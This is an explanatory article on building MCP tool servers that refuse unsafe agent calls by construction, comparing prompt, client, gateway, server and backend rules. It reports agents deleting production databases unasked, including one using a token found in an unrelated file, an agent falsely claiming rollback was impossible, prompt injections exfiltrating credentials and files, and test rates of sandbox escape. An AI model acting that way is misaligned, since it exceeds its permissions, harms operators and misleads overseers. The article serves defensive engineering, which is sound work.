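# Refusal by construction in AI tool servers: how a server can block unsafe agent actions, and where input filters fail

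## What a tool server is and where a refusal can be placed

A tool server is a program that offers an AI agent a list of operations, called tools, on a real system, called the backend, and carries out the ones the agent requests. The backend may be a database, a payment account, a mailbox or a folder of files. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. The model writes a request, the software sends it to the server and adds the answer to the model's input, and the model writes the next request. Each request is a tool call and consists of a tool's name and its arguments.

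Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 MCP servers are detectable on the public internet.

An online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers. The shop's tool server offers the agent four tools, which look up an order, issue a refund, query the shop's database and send an email. Only the server holds the keys to the database, the payment provider and the mail service, so the agent can act on the shop's money or records only by sending the server a request, which the server can refuse.

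### From the model's output to the backend and back

The software around the model is called the client, or harness. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) distinguishes the host application from the client, which is a connector inside it, but the two can be treated as one when discussing refusal.

The client first sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. *Tools* (2026), the tools section of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, allows this list to depend on the authorisation sent with the request. The shop's server could therefore show the refund tool only to callers whose credentials allow refunds. The list must not depend on the connection or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

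The client copies the definitions into the model's input. Now a customer writes that a mug arrived broken, and the model produces output that names the refund tool and fills in the arguments. So far this is only text, and no money has moved. The client turns the text into a `tools/call` message, which (without its metadata) might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
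  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 18.50 }
  }
}
```

The message may pass through a gateway, a program between client and server that inspects, forwards or refuses tool calls. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), messages over HTTP have had to repeat the method and tool name in their headers since July 2026, so a gateway can read the tool name without opening the body. But if the gateway checks only the header and the server uses the body, a message whose header and body don't match can get past the gateway's rule. The protocol has an error code for this, and Liu's *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) lists such mismatches among the attacks that a server setup should withstand.

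The server matches the tool's name to a piece of its own code and runs it. For a refund, that code contacts the payment provider with the shop's key. The provider applies its own permissions, moves the money or declines, and replies. The server wraps the reply in a result and sends it to the client, which adds it to the model's input. Results also matter for safety because their text can steer the next call. For example, a complaint stored with an order may contain a sentence that reads like an instruction. It is called prompt injection when an agent follows such a sentence.

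The July 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol. In earlier versions, a connection opened with a handshake, and the server could store information about that connection. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). A server that refuses requests has to adjust to this in two ways.

The client may put its name in the metadata, but Liu points out that this description is optional and does not prove who is calling. Proof has to come from a credential such as an access token, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) authorisation rules require a server to check that the token names that server as its intended recipient.

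The other concerns memory. If the shop's server needs to keep track of a half-finished return, it gives the model a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The model can pass back the wrong handle, or one it found in somebody else's email. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance for servers that authenticate their callers, having a handle therefore gives the caller no rights, and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorised to use it.

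### Five places for a rule

Suppose the shop wants no refund to exceed what the customer paid. MCP does not specify where that rule goes. In an April 2026 post about its own software for governing agents, Microsoft notes that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against policy before it runs. The shop's developers can put the rule in any of five places, which differ in who can change the rule and how a call can get around it.

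| Place | Who can change the rule | How a call gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions in the model's input) | The operator who writes it, though other text in the input can compete with it | The model outputs the call anyway |
| Client | Whoever builds, configures or replaces the client, which may include an agent with access to its settings files | Another program sends the request to the server |
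| Gateway | The gateway's operator | The client connects to the server directly |
| Server | The server's operator | The agent reaches the backend by another road, such as a second server or a stray password |
| Backend | The backend's administrator | A more powerful credential lifts the restriction |

The prompt and the client are on the agent's side of the connection, and the server cannot tell whether either worked. A gateway is outside the agent's control only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) takes from Ethane, an earlier design for centrally controlled networks, the principle that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the place that enforces it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a gateway that meets this condition because the servers behind it accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity.

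With that arrangement, it matters little whether a check runs in the gateway or in the server. Liu implemented the same eight security rules twice, once in a central runtime and once split between a gateway and a server. Both versions blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Because Liu designed the rules, the test cases and both programs, these results are weak evidence about unanticipated attacks, but they do support the narrower claim that the checks themselves matter more than where they run.

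A refusal in the backend is the hardest to bypass, but the backend has the least information about the task. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose task is to summarise the issues of one engineering project, but whose credential can read many. The backend treats a read of any of those projects as valid, even though the organisation considers only one to be part of the task. Similarly, the payment provider may be able to cap the shop's refunds, but it has no information showing that this customer bought a mug or that this agent is supposed to be dealing with the mug.

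Real installations refuse actions in more than one place. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub's agentic-workflows system uses a read-only MCP server, runs write operations in a separate job with its own permissions, and lets an agent see only the tools named on an allowlist in the gateway.

### Refusal by construction

Refusal by construction is a design in which a forbidden action fails because of how the server works, whatever the agent says or intends. The phrase is a description, not an established term, and people who build such systems use various names for them. Millstone and colleagues call theirs out-of-band policy enforcement, and Microsoft uses the term runtime governance. The design takes two forms.

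An omitted operation is an action that no tool on the server can perform. The shop's server has no tool for changing a customer's password, so no code handles a request to change one, however the agent words it. This protection fails if another tool can make the same change, and the database tool is the most likely to. If it accepts any statement in SQL, the usual language for databases, and its database account has write access, the agent can use it to change passwords, delete records and make many other changes.

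A server can hide a tool by leaving it out of its answer to `tools/list` and still run it for a caller who knows the name. Millstone and colleagues say that a tool that remains callable needs enforcement on the path where it runs.

A checked operation is an action the server performs only if the call passes a test. Refunds have to be checked operations, since issuing them is part of the agent's job. Before contacting the payment provider, the server looks up the order, finds what the customer paid and what the shop has already returned, and refuses any amount above the remainder. The agent supplies the order number and the refund amount, but the server reads the price from the shop's own records. If the agent adds that a manager approved double the sum, the claim has no effect because the test doesn't take it as input. Liu applies the same principle to files and notes, where the server works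 out for itself which resource a call would touch and ignores the caller's hints.

If a server omits an operation, no faulty check can let an unsafe call through, but customers with a good reason to use the operation can't use it either. Putting the operation behind a check keeps it available for legitimate uses, but any unsafe use the check misses will get through.

### Roots in the 1970s

Both forms are much older than language models. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine but did little about what Anderson calls a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at data they aren't authorised to see.

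Anderson's proposal rests on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table, with users down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism must resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

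Anderson's report uses GCOS III, an operating system then in use, as an example of a system that fails these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that restriction, even while working on a user's behalf. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was also far too big to verify. A tool server makes the same mistake if it checks the ordinary tools but lets a debugging tool skip the check. By Anderson's reasoning, any code exempt from the monitor becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements.

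Anderson described a query system that closely resembles a modern tool server. He thought such a system could be made secure even on an existing computer that could not withstand hostile programmers. The monitor would have to be part of the query system and check every reference to the database, and users would have to be limited to the query system's facilities, with no way to program the machine. The remaining risk was that someone who helped build the system had left a trap door in it. An agent that can only call tools is in the same position as those users.

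*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the three requirements to an MCP gateway. The gateway is the only route between client and tool server, it runs in a separate process from the model, and its rules form four deterministic layers that people can test one at a time. However, whether it is the only route depends on the installation rather than the program, because a second connection to the tool server would bypass the gateway.

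*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes something similar to a tool server, called a protected subsystem. It consists of data and procedures. Only those procedures can access the data, and outsiders can call them only at designated entry points. A tool server in front of a database fits this description as long as the database accepts no other callers.

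The same paper sets out eight design principles, and three of them recur constantly in work on tool servers:

- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority. This makes shortcuts suspect. If a server remembers that a caller passed a check last week, it also has to notice when the caller's permissions change.
- Least privilege: each program and each user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. The shop's order lookup should not run on a database account that can also delete orders.
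- Fail-safe defaults: a request fails unless some rule permits it.

The argument for fail-safe defaults is that they make mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants permission usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids an action tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle to E. Glaser, who also chaired Anderson's panel.

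### Whom the server trusts

A threat model sets out who might cause harm, what they can do, and which parts of the system the designer trusts. For a server that refuses by construction, the untrusted party is the agent, whatever the reason for a bad call. An improper refund, for example, could have several causes. The client's code may contain a bug that sends the same request twice. The model may confuse two customers with similar names, or follow an instruction to pay that someone planted in an order note. The agent may also be pursuing a goal of its own, such as ending conversations quickly, and issue refunds to achieve it. In every case, the server receives a tool's name and some arguments.

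Millstone and colleagues state that their guarantees do not depend on telling such causes apart. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, assumes that the agent proposes forbidden calls deliberately. Under this assumption, the designer does not have to determine what the agent intended, which is very hard to do. The assumption also guards against "overreliance on the LLM", which the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists as a threat. Developers build tools that permit too much because they expect the model to use them correctly. The model may then make a mistake or be compromised by an injection, or the operator may replace it with a weaker one that lacks the same safeguards.

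A server that distrusts its agents can also block useful work. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials against simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. In the main comparison, their boundary reduced the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action went through, from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share completed without a violation rose by 21.8 percentage points. The evaluation left out production write controls, so it is better evidence for a lookup tool than for a refund tool.

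The server, its rules, its credentials and the people who administer them are on the trusted side. The agent may call tools, but it may not edit the rules or issue approvals. Some installations break these assumptions. According to Padilla, a local MCP server runs on the user's machine under the user's identity. If the shop ran its server that way and also gave the agent a tool for writing files on that machine, the agent might be able to rewrite the server's rules.

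A trustworthy server also cannot make up for bad information or missing rules. *Agenra* describes a compromised directory that returns the wrong address. The monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses, and the message is sent there anyway. If the shop never wrote down that refunds need a matching order, no mechanism will enforce that rule.

### What the specification requires of servers

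The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification puts four duties on servers that offer tools. In the shop they might come to something like this:

- "Validate all tool inputs": the refund amount is a positive number, and the order exists.
- "Implement proper access controls": this caller may issue refunds, and may do so for this order.
- "Rate limit tool invocations": no caller can issue a thousand refunds in a minute.
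- "Sanitize tool outputs": an order lookup does not return the customer's full card number.

The specification uses the word MUST for these server duties, which in technical standards means an absolute requirement. It uses only SHOULD for the client's duties, which include asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and keeping a log, so the server has the firmer obligations.

The specification does not explain how to meet them. It leaves open what makes an input valid beyond its format, which controls are proper and how many calls are too many. A developer could check only that the refund amount is a number and call the input validated. The protocol would not catch this, and the Model Context Protocol specification of 2025 states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Developers may still do more than this. Liu observes that MCP does not prohibit access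 lists, reference monitors or trusted gateways.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication. Padilla tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting programs limited access. The figures are compatible because the samples differ and OAuth is an optional authentication method in MCP. Some open servers, such as a public weather service, presumably have nothing to protect.

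That excuse does not apply to another of Padilla's findings, 687 tool instances that let a caller run commands on the server's machine with no access controls. Anderson's reference monitor assumes reliable identification of every user at all times, so a server that has not identified its caller cannot look up the caller's row in the table.

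## Why rules in the prompt or the client do not bind an agent

When a server checks nothing, the only rules are in the prompt and the client. The shop's developers could write "never refund more than the customer paid" into the system prompt. Adding it takes a minute and requires no code, and the agent will follow it most of the time.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on everything in its input, and the software running the model picks one. The refund rule is part of that input. Models are trained to give such instructions a lot of weight, so the rule makes an excessive refund much less likely. But the model can still request a refund of $500 for an $18.50 mug, and other text in the input, such as a customer's threats or a planted order note, can make that request more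 likely.

Anthropic applies this reasoning to its own defences in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). It groups system prompts with training and classifiers (models that screen text or actions). All three affect what an agent tends to do, but they do not limit what it can do.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side a few days later in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails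 fix that*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this it needed an API token, a string that lets a program act for a Railway customer, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it also allowed every other operation on the account.

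The agent then sent Railway's API a single delete request that named the production volume. The API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the backups disappeared from view with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

The agent's written rules came from Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to guess and a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused its action, but Crane says the rules it cited match Cursor's documented prompt and the project's rules. As quoted, the rule about destructive commands covers only git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it does not cover a request to a hosting company.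 A careful employee would have seen that the same caution applied to a database.

Crane wrote that the backups were in the same volume and were lost with it, and that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. The company restored that copy and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

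On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored it within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. So the widely repeated claim that the agent destroyed the database and every backup is wrong, although PocketOS had no way to know that on Saturday.

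The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower access existed, but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation now lists a token type that works in only one environment. A staging token of that type could not have deleted the production volume.

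According to Cooper, the agent called a legacy endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. However, the endpoint was working as documented. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee quoted the API documentation as saying that the deletion is permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects.

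Railway then extended that window to the API, a change it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). A request to delete a volume now starts a 48-hour wait during which the customer can undo it, and Railway also delays deleting the backups. The delay applies to any program that sends the request, regardless of its prompt. The server doesn't refuse the request, though, so a customer who doesn't notice it within two days can still lose the data.

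A carefully designed MCP server would not have prevented the deletion either, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API with a general-purpose command-line program. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's own MCP server has a fixed set of tools, so an agent effectively "can't go rogue" through it. That holds only if the agent has no other route to the API, and this one had found a token on disk.

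In 2025, before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database even though he had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. Vanlightly recounts that the agent then said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

People still recommend prompt rules as protection. In dimau's forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway customer asked how to stop an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway has no read-only tokens. It suggested using the MCP server and adding custom instructions that tell the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS's agent already had similar instructions.

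### How often defences in the model fail

Anthropic's May 2026 figures indicate how much protection the model itself provides. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adjusting to earlier failures, the success rate was 5 to 6%.

Small risks add up when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The measured rate is lower, perhaps because every attempt fails against some targets. But an attacker can easily send the shop 100 complaints, and one success may be enough to get the money.

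Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that handles approvals instead of asking the user each time. It catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they take effect. The other 17% or so get through, and their number depends on how often the model attempts such actions. The deletion at PocketOS was an action of this kind, although the agent there was running in Cursor.

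The worst result came from a security exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like a routine task, but one step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are designed to catch actions the user didn't ask for, but here the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of reach.

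Later models have generally resisted prompt injection better, but not every release improved on the last. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that it was somewhat less robust against prompt injection than Opus 4.7, though added safeguards closed the gap in practice. An operator who relied on the model alone could therefore have lost some protection by upgrading. The Decoder reports that on a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, released in July 2026, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

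A model that resists attackers can still make ordinary mistakes. In the same month, Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

The newest figures come from a test that is closer to what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, in 3.1%.

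This is a large improvement within one line of models, and the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower, since the test was designed to elicit this behaviour. But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A rate of 3.1% across 1,800 scenarios is also more than 50 cases. That might be acceptable when an agent is drafting emails, but probably not when it can damage a company's only production database.

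### Rules in the client

A rule in the client is firmer than one in the prompt because ordinary code enforces it. If the model produces a call to delete a database, the client can block it. When Claude Code launched, it let the agent read files freely but asked the user before letting it write a file, run a command or use the network.

A rule set in a client covers only the calls that pass through that client. According to Abdelwahab, any MCP-compatible client can connect to Railway's MCP server, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot. If a team forbids deletions in Cursor's settings and one developer switches to Codex, the rule no longer applies to that developer's agent, and nothing on the server shows this. Even within one client, a rule that blocks a particular MCP tool does not stop the agent from reaching the same backend with a terminal command.

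Users can also switch a rule off. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, but a process outside the sandbox decides whether to use it for each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a click by a tired user can get a command run outside the sandbox. Users also become less attentive over time. They approved about 93% of permission prompts, and experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted it more often.

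A client's rules can also fail because of bugs. Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after the user had told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

Claude Code had a different kind of flaw, which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, a command that the client runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and so ran the attacker's command. No prompt rule could have prevented this, because the model was not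 involved. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before reading the project's settings.

Servers have bugs too, but when Railway fixed its API, the fix covered every program that calls it. Each client needs its own fix, which users have to install.

### What the client knows and the server does not

The case for client-side rules rests mainly on information. Some of what a good decision needs is available only there.

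| Question | Client | Server |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | It has the conversation | It usually receives only a tool name and arguments |
| What has the agent read? | It has the results from every server it uses | It has only the results it returned |
| Is a person, a script or an agent behind the call? | It usually has this information | It sees a credential |
| What would the call really affect? | It has the agent's description, which may be a guess | It can look up the target |
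| What have other callers done? | It has only its own history | It can record every call it receives |

At PocketOS, the conversation in the client was about a staging task, and nobody had asked for a deletion. Railway's API received a valid token and a volume ID, and it treated the request like one from an automated deployment script. But Railway could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to, while the agent was guessing at it.

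Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work that ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, shows how much the client's information can matter. The virtual machine blocked network traffic except to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because the API's address was on the approved list.

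Anthropic's servers could not easily have caught this, because a request from Cowork looks like one from any other program with a valid key. But the virtual machine had its own session token, so Anthropic put a proxy inside the machine that rejects any request to Anthropic's API carrying a different credential. The proxy enforces a client-side rule, but unlike a line in the prompt, the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

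The user's request can mislead a client as well, as the phishing exercise showed. A server also can't trust the client to supply the missing context, since a faulty or hostile client can send anything. The server can safely use the client's information as a further reason to refuse an action, but not as grounds to allow one it would otherwise refuse. If a customer has only asked when a mug will arrive, the shop's client can stop an $18.50 refund that the server would have allowed. If the client reports that the customer is owed $500 for the mug, the server should still refuse a refund of that amount.

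## Leaving dangerous operations out of the tool set

A server can refuse a $500 refund for an $18.50 mug by comparing the amount with the order. It can also offer a refund tool that has no field for an amount, so no call can request $500. Omitting the operation is the stronger method, provided no other tool can perform it.

### General and narrow tools

The payment company Stripe runs an MCP server with a general tool, `stripe_api_write`, which sends API requests that create, change or delete something. The server's documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, lists at least 40 such operations, including issuing a refund, cancelling a subscription, deleting a coupon and changing tax settings. Each operation has its own arguments, so the number of different calls is practically unlimited. The database host Supabase has an equivalent tool, `execute_sql`, which runs whatever SQL statement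 the agent writes.

Levelbrook's *The Support Tool That Replaced Itself* (2026) describes a server built for a software company. Whenever a customer's record needed editing, the company's support staff used to call an engineer, who changed the production database over a shared screen. The new server has tools that each do one job, such as `correct_signatory_on_contract` and `void_and_reissue_line_item`, and it has no `update_contract_row`. Levelbrook argues that a model will use a vague tool "confidently and incorrectly", whereas a tool with a stated purpose can refuse anything outside that purpose.

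Adding a narrow tool does not restrict an agent that can still use a general one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks even though they had not yet tried every narrow one. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10% of tasks.

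The narrow tools in this test sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and these errors changed which tools the models chose. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 tasks. It switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may choose better, but an agent may well react to a refusal as it does to a lost connection. If the server refuses its refund call, it may try the general payment tool next.

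Stripe's server used to be less general. In June 2026, *Expose Only the MCP Tools You Choose* (Davies, 2026) listed a separate `create_refund` tool next to `stripe_api_write`. Stripe's current list has no `create_refund`, and refunds go through `stripe_api_write`. Davies points out that a gateway filter can only be as fine as the tools behind it. In June, an operator who filtered by tool name could let an agent issue refunds and block the general write tool, but now has to allow both or neither.

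Stripe instead sets different approval rules for operations within the same tool. When an agent acting for a user requests a refund, that user may have to approve it in Stripe's dashboard, while other operations of the tool don't need this approval. A client that displays only the tool's name can't show which operations need it.

### A refund tool for the shop

Suppose the online shop starts with a general payment tool that takes an HTTP method, a path in the payment provider's API and a request body. The agent needs it only for refunds. The shop's developers could replace it with the `issue_refund` tool from the earlier example, which takes an order number and an amount, and check the amount on every call. Or they could remove the amount too:

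```json
{
  "name": "refund_item",
  "description": "Refund items from one of the customer's orders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 12 },
      "line": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50 },
      "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10 },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
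        "enum": ["damaged", "not_received", "wrong_item", "returned"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "line", "quantity", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema uses JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing which data a program accepts. `line` is the item's position in the order, and `enum` lists the only permitted values for the reason. The schema rejects a quantity of −3 or 500 and any reason outside the list. The fixed list also keeps the agent from copying a customer's text into the reason field.

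A schema describes only the form of a call, not what order A-1042 contains, so the server's code has to look up the order and work out the refund. When a customer logs in to the chat, the shop's login system issues a token for that customer, and the client sends it with each call. The server looks for the order among that customer's orders, reads the item's price, and subtracts anything it has already refunded. Then it tells the payment provider to refund the card used for the purchase.

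If the order is for one mug, only four calls can succeed, and they differ only in the reason given for the refund. Each returns $18.50 to the same card. After one succeeds, the other three fail because nothing is left to refund.

| Misuse | General payment tool | Narrow refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a coupon or cancel a subscription | Possible | Impossible, since no argument stands for it |
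| Send money to someone who never paid | Possible if the provider's API offers transfers | Impossible, since the server picks the recipient |
| Refund more than the item cost | Possible up to the provider's own limit | Impossible, since the server reads the price |
| Refund a stranger's order | Possible | Impossible with a token for one customer |
| Refund the wrong order of the same customer | Possible | Possible |
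| Refund a mug that arrived intact | Possible | Possible |

"Impossible" here means impossible as long as the lookup code works and the agent has no other route to the payment provider. The last two misuses remain possible because they look exactly like legitimate refunds. The server has no record of whether the mug broke, and a customer who lies convincingly will get the money. But if the customer has bought goods worth $90 in total, the agent can give away at most $90 in that conversation, whatever the customer writes.

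### Order numbers and other identifiers

The refund tool still lets the agent choose an order number, and the number may be wrong or stolen. The Model Context Protocol's guidance on handles covers this case: "a handle is a name, not a capability". In computer security, a capability is a reference that gives access to whoever holds it, while a name only identifies something.

An order number is poor proof that someone may see an order, because anyone who has order A-1042 can guess that A-1043 exists. The shop's server therefore takes the customer's identity from the token on every call and uses the order number only to pick among that customer's orders. If the agent finds a stranger's order number in an email and tries it, the search returns nothing.

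Some servers don't authenticate their callers, so anyone who has the handle can use it. The same guidance recommends making such handles long and random, so that nobody can guess them, and having them expire. That is secure enough for an anonymous visitor's shopping basket, but not for refunds.

A server can also remove the identifier from the tool. A Supabase account can hold many projects, and the agent normally chooses one with a `project_id` argument. If the user ties the server to one project, the server can reach only that project, and the tools for listing and creating projects disappear. Supabase's ready-made schemas for this mode also omit `project_id`. The agent then can't confuse a test project with the production one, as long as the user picked the right project at the start.

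### Undeclared arguments

The last line of the refund tool's schema, `"additionalProperties": false`, forbids any field beyond the four. It works only if code checks each call against the schema before the tool runs. According to Srclight's *ironmcp*, the documentation of a package for hardening MCP servers, most MCP software kits silently drop any argument that a tool doesn't declare and run the tool anyway. An agent that misspells `project` in a search gets results from every project and no warning.

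If a server drops an argument it doesn't recognize, the agent still can't exceed the tool's limits, but a call meant to be safe can do harm. Levelbrook's tools take an argument called `dry_run`, which makes the server show what would change without changing anything. An agent used to such tools might add `"dry_run": true` to a refund call. If the shop's server ignores the argument, the customer gets a real refund, though the agent only asked for a preview.

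The ironmcp package rejects any call with an unknown argument, names the argument and reports that nothing ran. It also puts `additionalProperties: false` in the schema it sends to clients, so the published schema matches what the server does. The MCP specification recommends the same setting for tools that take no arguments, because `"type": "object"` alone accepts any fields the agent adds.

### Hidden tools and rejected calls

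Levelbrook describes a company where first-level support staff see only some of the tools that third-level staff see. Since a client can still call a hidden tool by name, the server also checks the employee's role on every call.

GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories, shortens the list mainly for convenience. GitHub (2026) explains in a January announcement that hiding tools "reduces clutter" and prevents errors. What happens depends on the type of access token:

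- With a classic personal token, the server looks up the token's permissions at startup and hides the tools that need others.
- With a newer fine-grained token, it shows every tool and leaves the refusal to GitHub's API.
- With OAuth on the remote server, it asks the user for an additional permission when a tool needs one.

According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, if the lookup for a classic token fails, perhaps because of a network problem, the server logs a warning and shows all tools. This does little harm because GitHub's API still rejects whatever the token doesn't permit, but it would be a serious flaw if the tool list were the only protection.

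Calling a hidden tool by name is an easy way to test whether a server rejects it. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes this test on GitHub's server, run locally in a mode that hides every tool that can write. `create_repository` was missing from the tool list, and calling it anyway returned an error that the tool was unknown. Davies ran the same test on a gateway from the company Zuplo, with `create_refund` as the hidden tool. The gateway rejected the call before it reached Stripe, with the same error it gives for a tool that has never existed. It also logged who made the call. Such an attempt can be an early sign that someone is manipulating an agent.

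Davies recommends an allowlist, which permits only the tools it names, over a denylist, which blocks certain tools and permits the rest. A denylist written today would let through any destructive tool Stripe adds next month. It can also miss an existing tool. In June, blocking only `create_refund` would not have prevented refunds because, by Davies's description, `stripe_api_write` could also issue them.

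An allowlist gives less protection if the agent can extend it. GitHub's guide describes a dynamic mode for the local server, which starts with three tools for finding and enabling groups of other tools. The model chooses which groups to enable. This keeps the tool list short, but the agent can still gain access to every tool in any group it can enable.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every visible tool as temporary authority and proposes exposing only the tools that the current task requires. MCP doesn't let a server shrink its tool list as a side effect of earlier calls, but the shop could issue a different token for each kind of task, and the server could use that token to decide which tools to list and which calls to refuse.

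### Read-only modes

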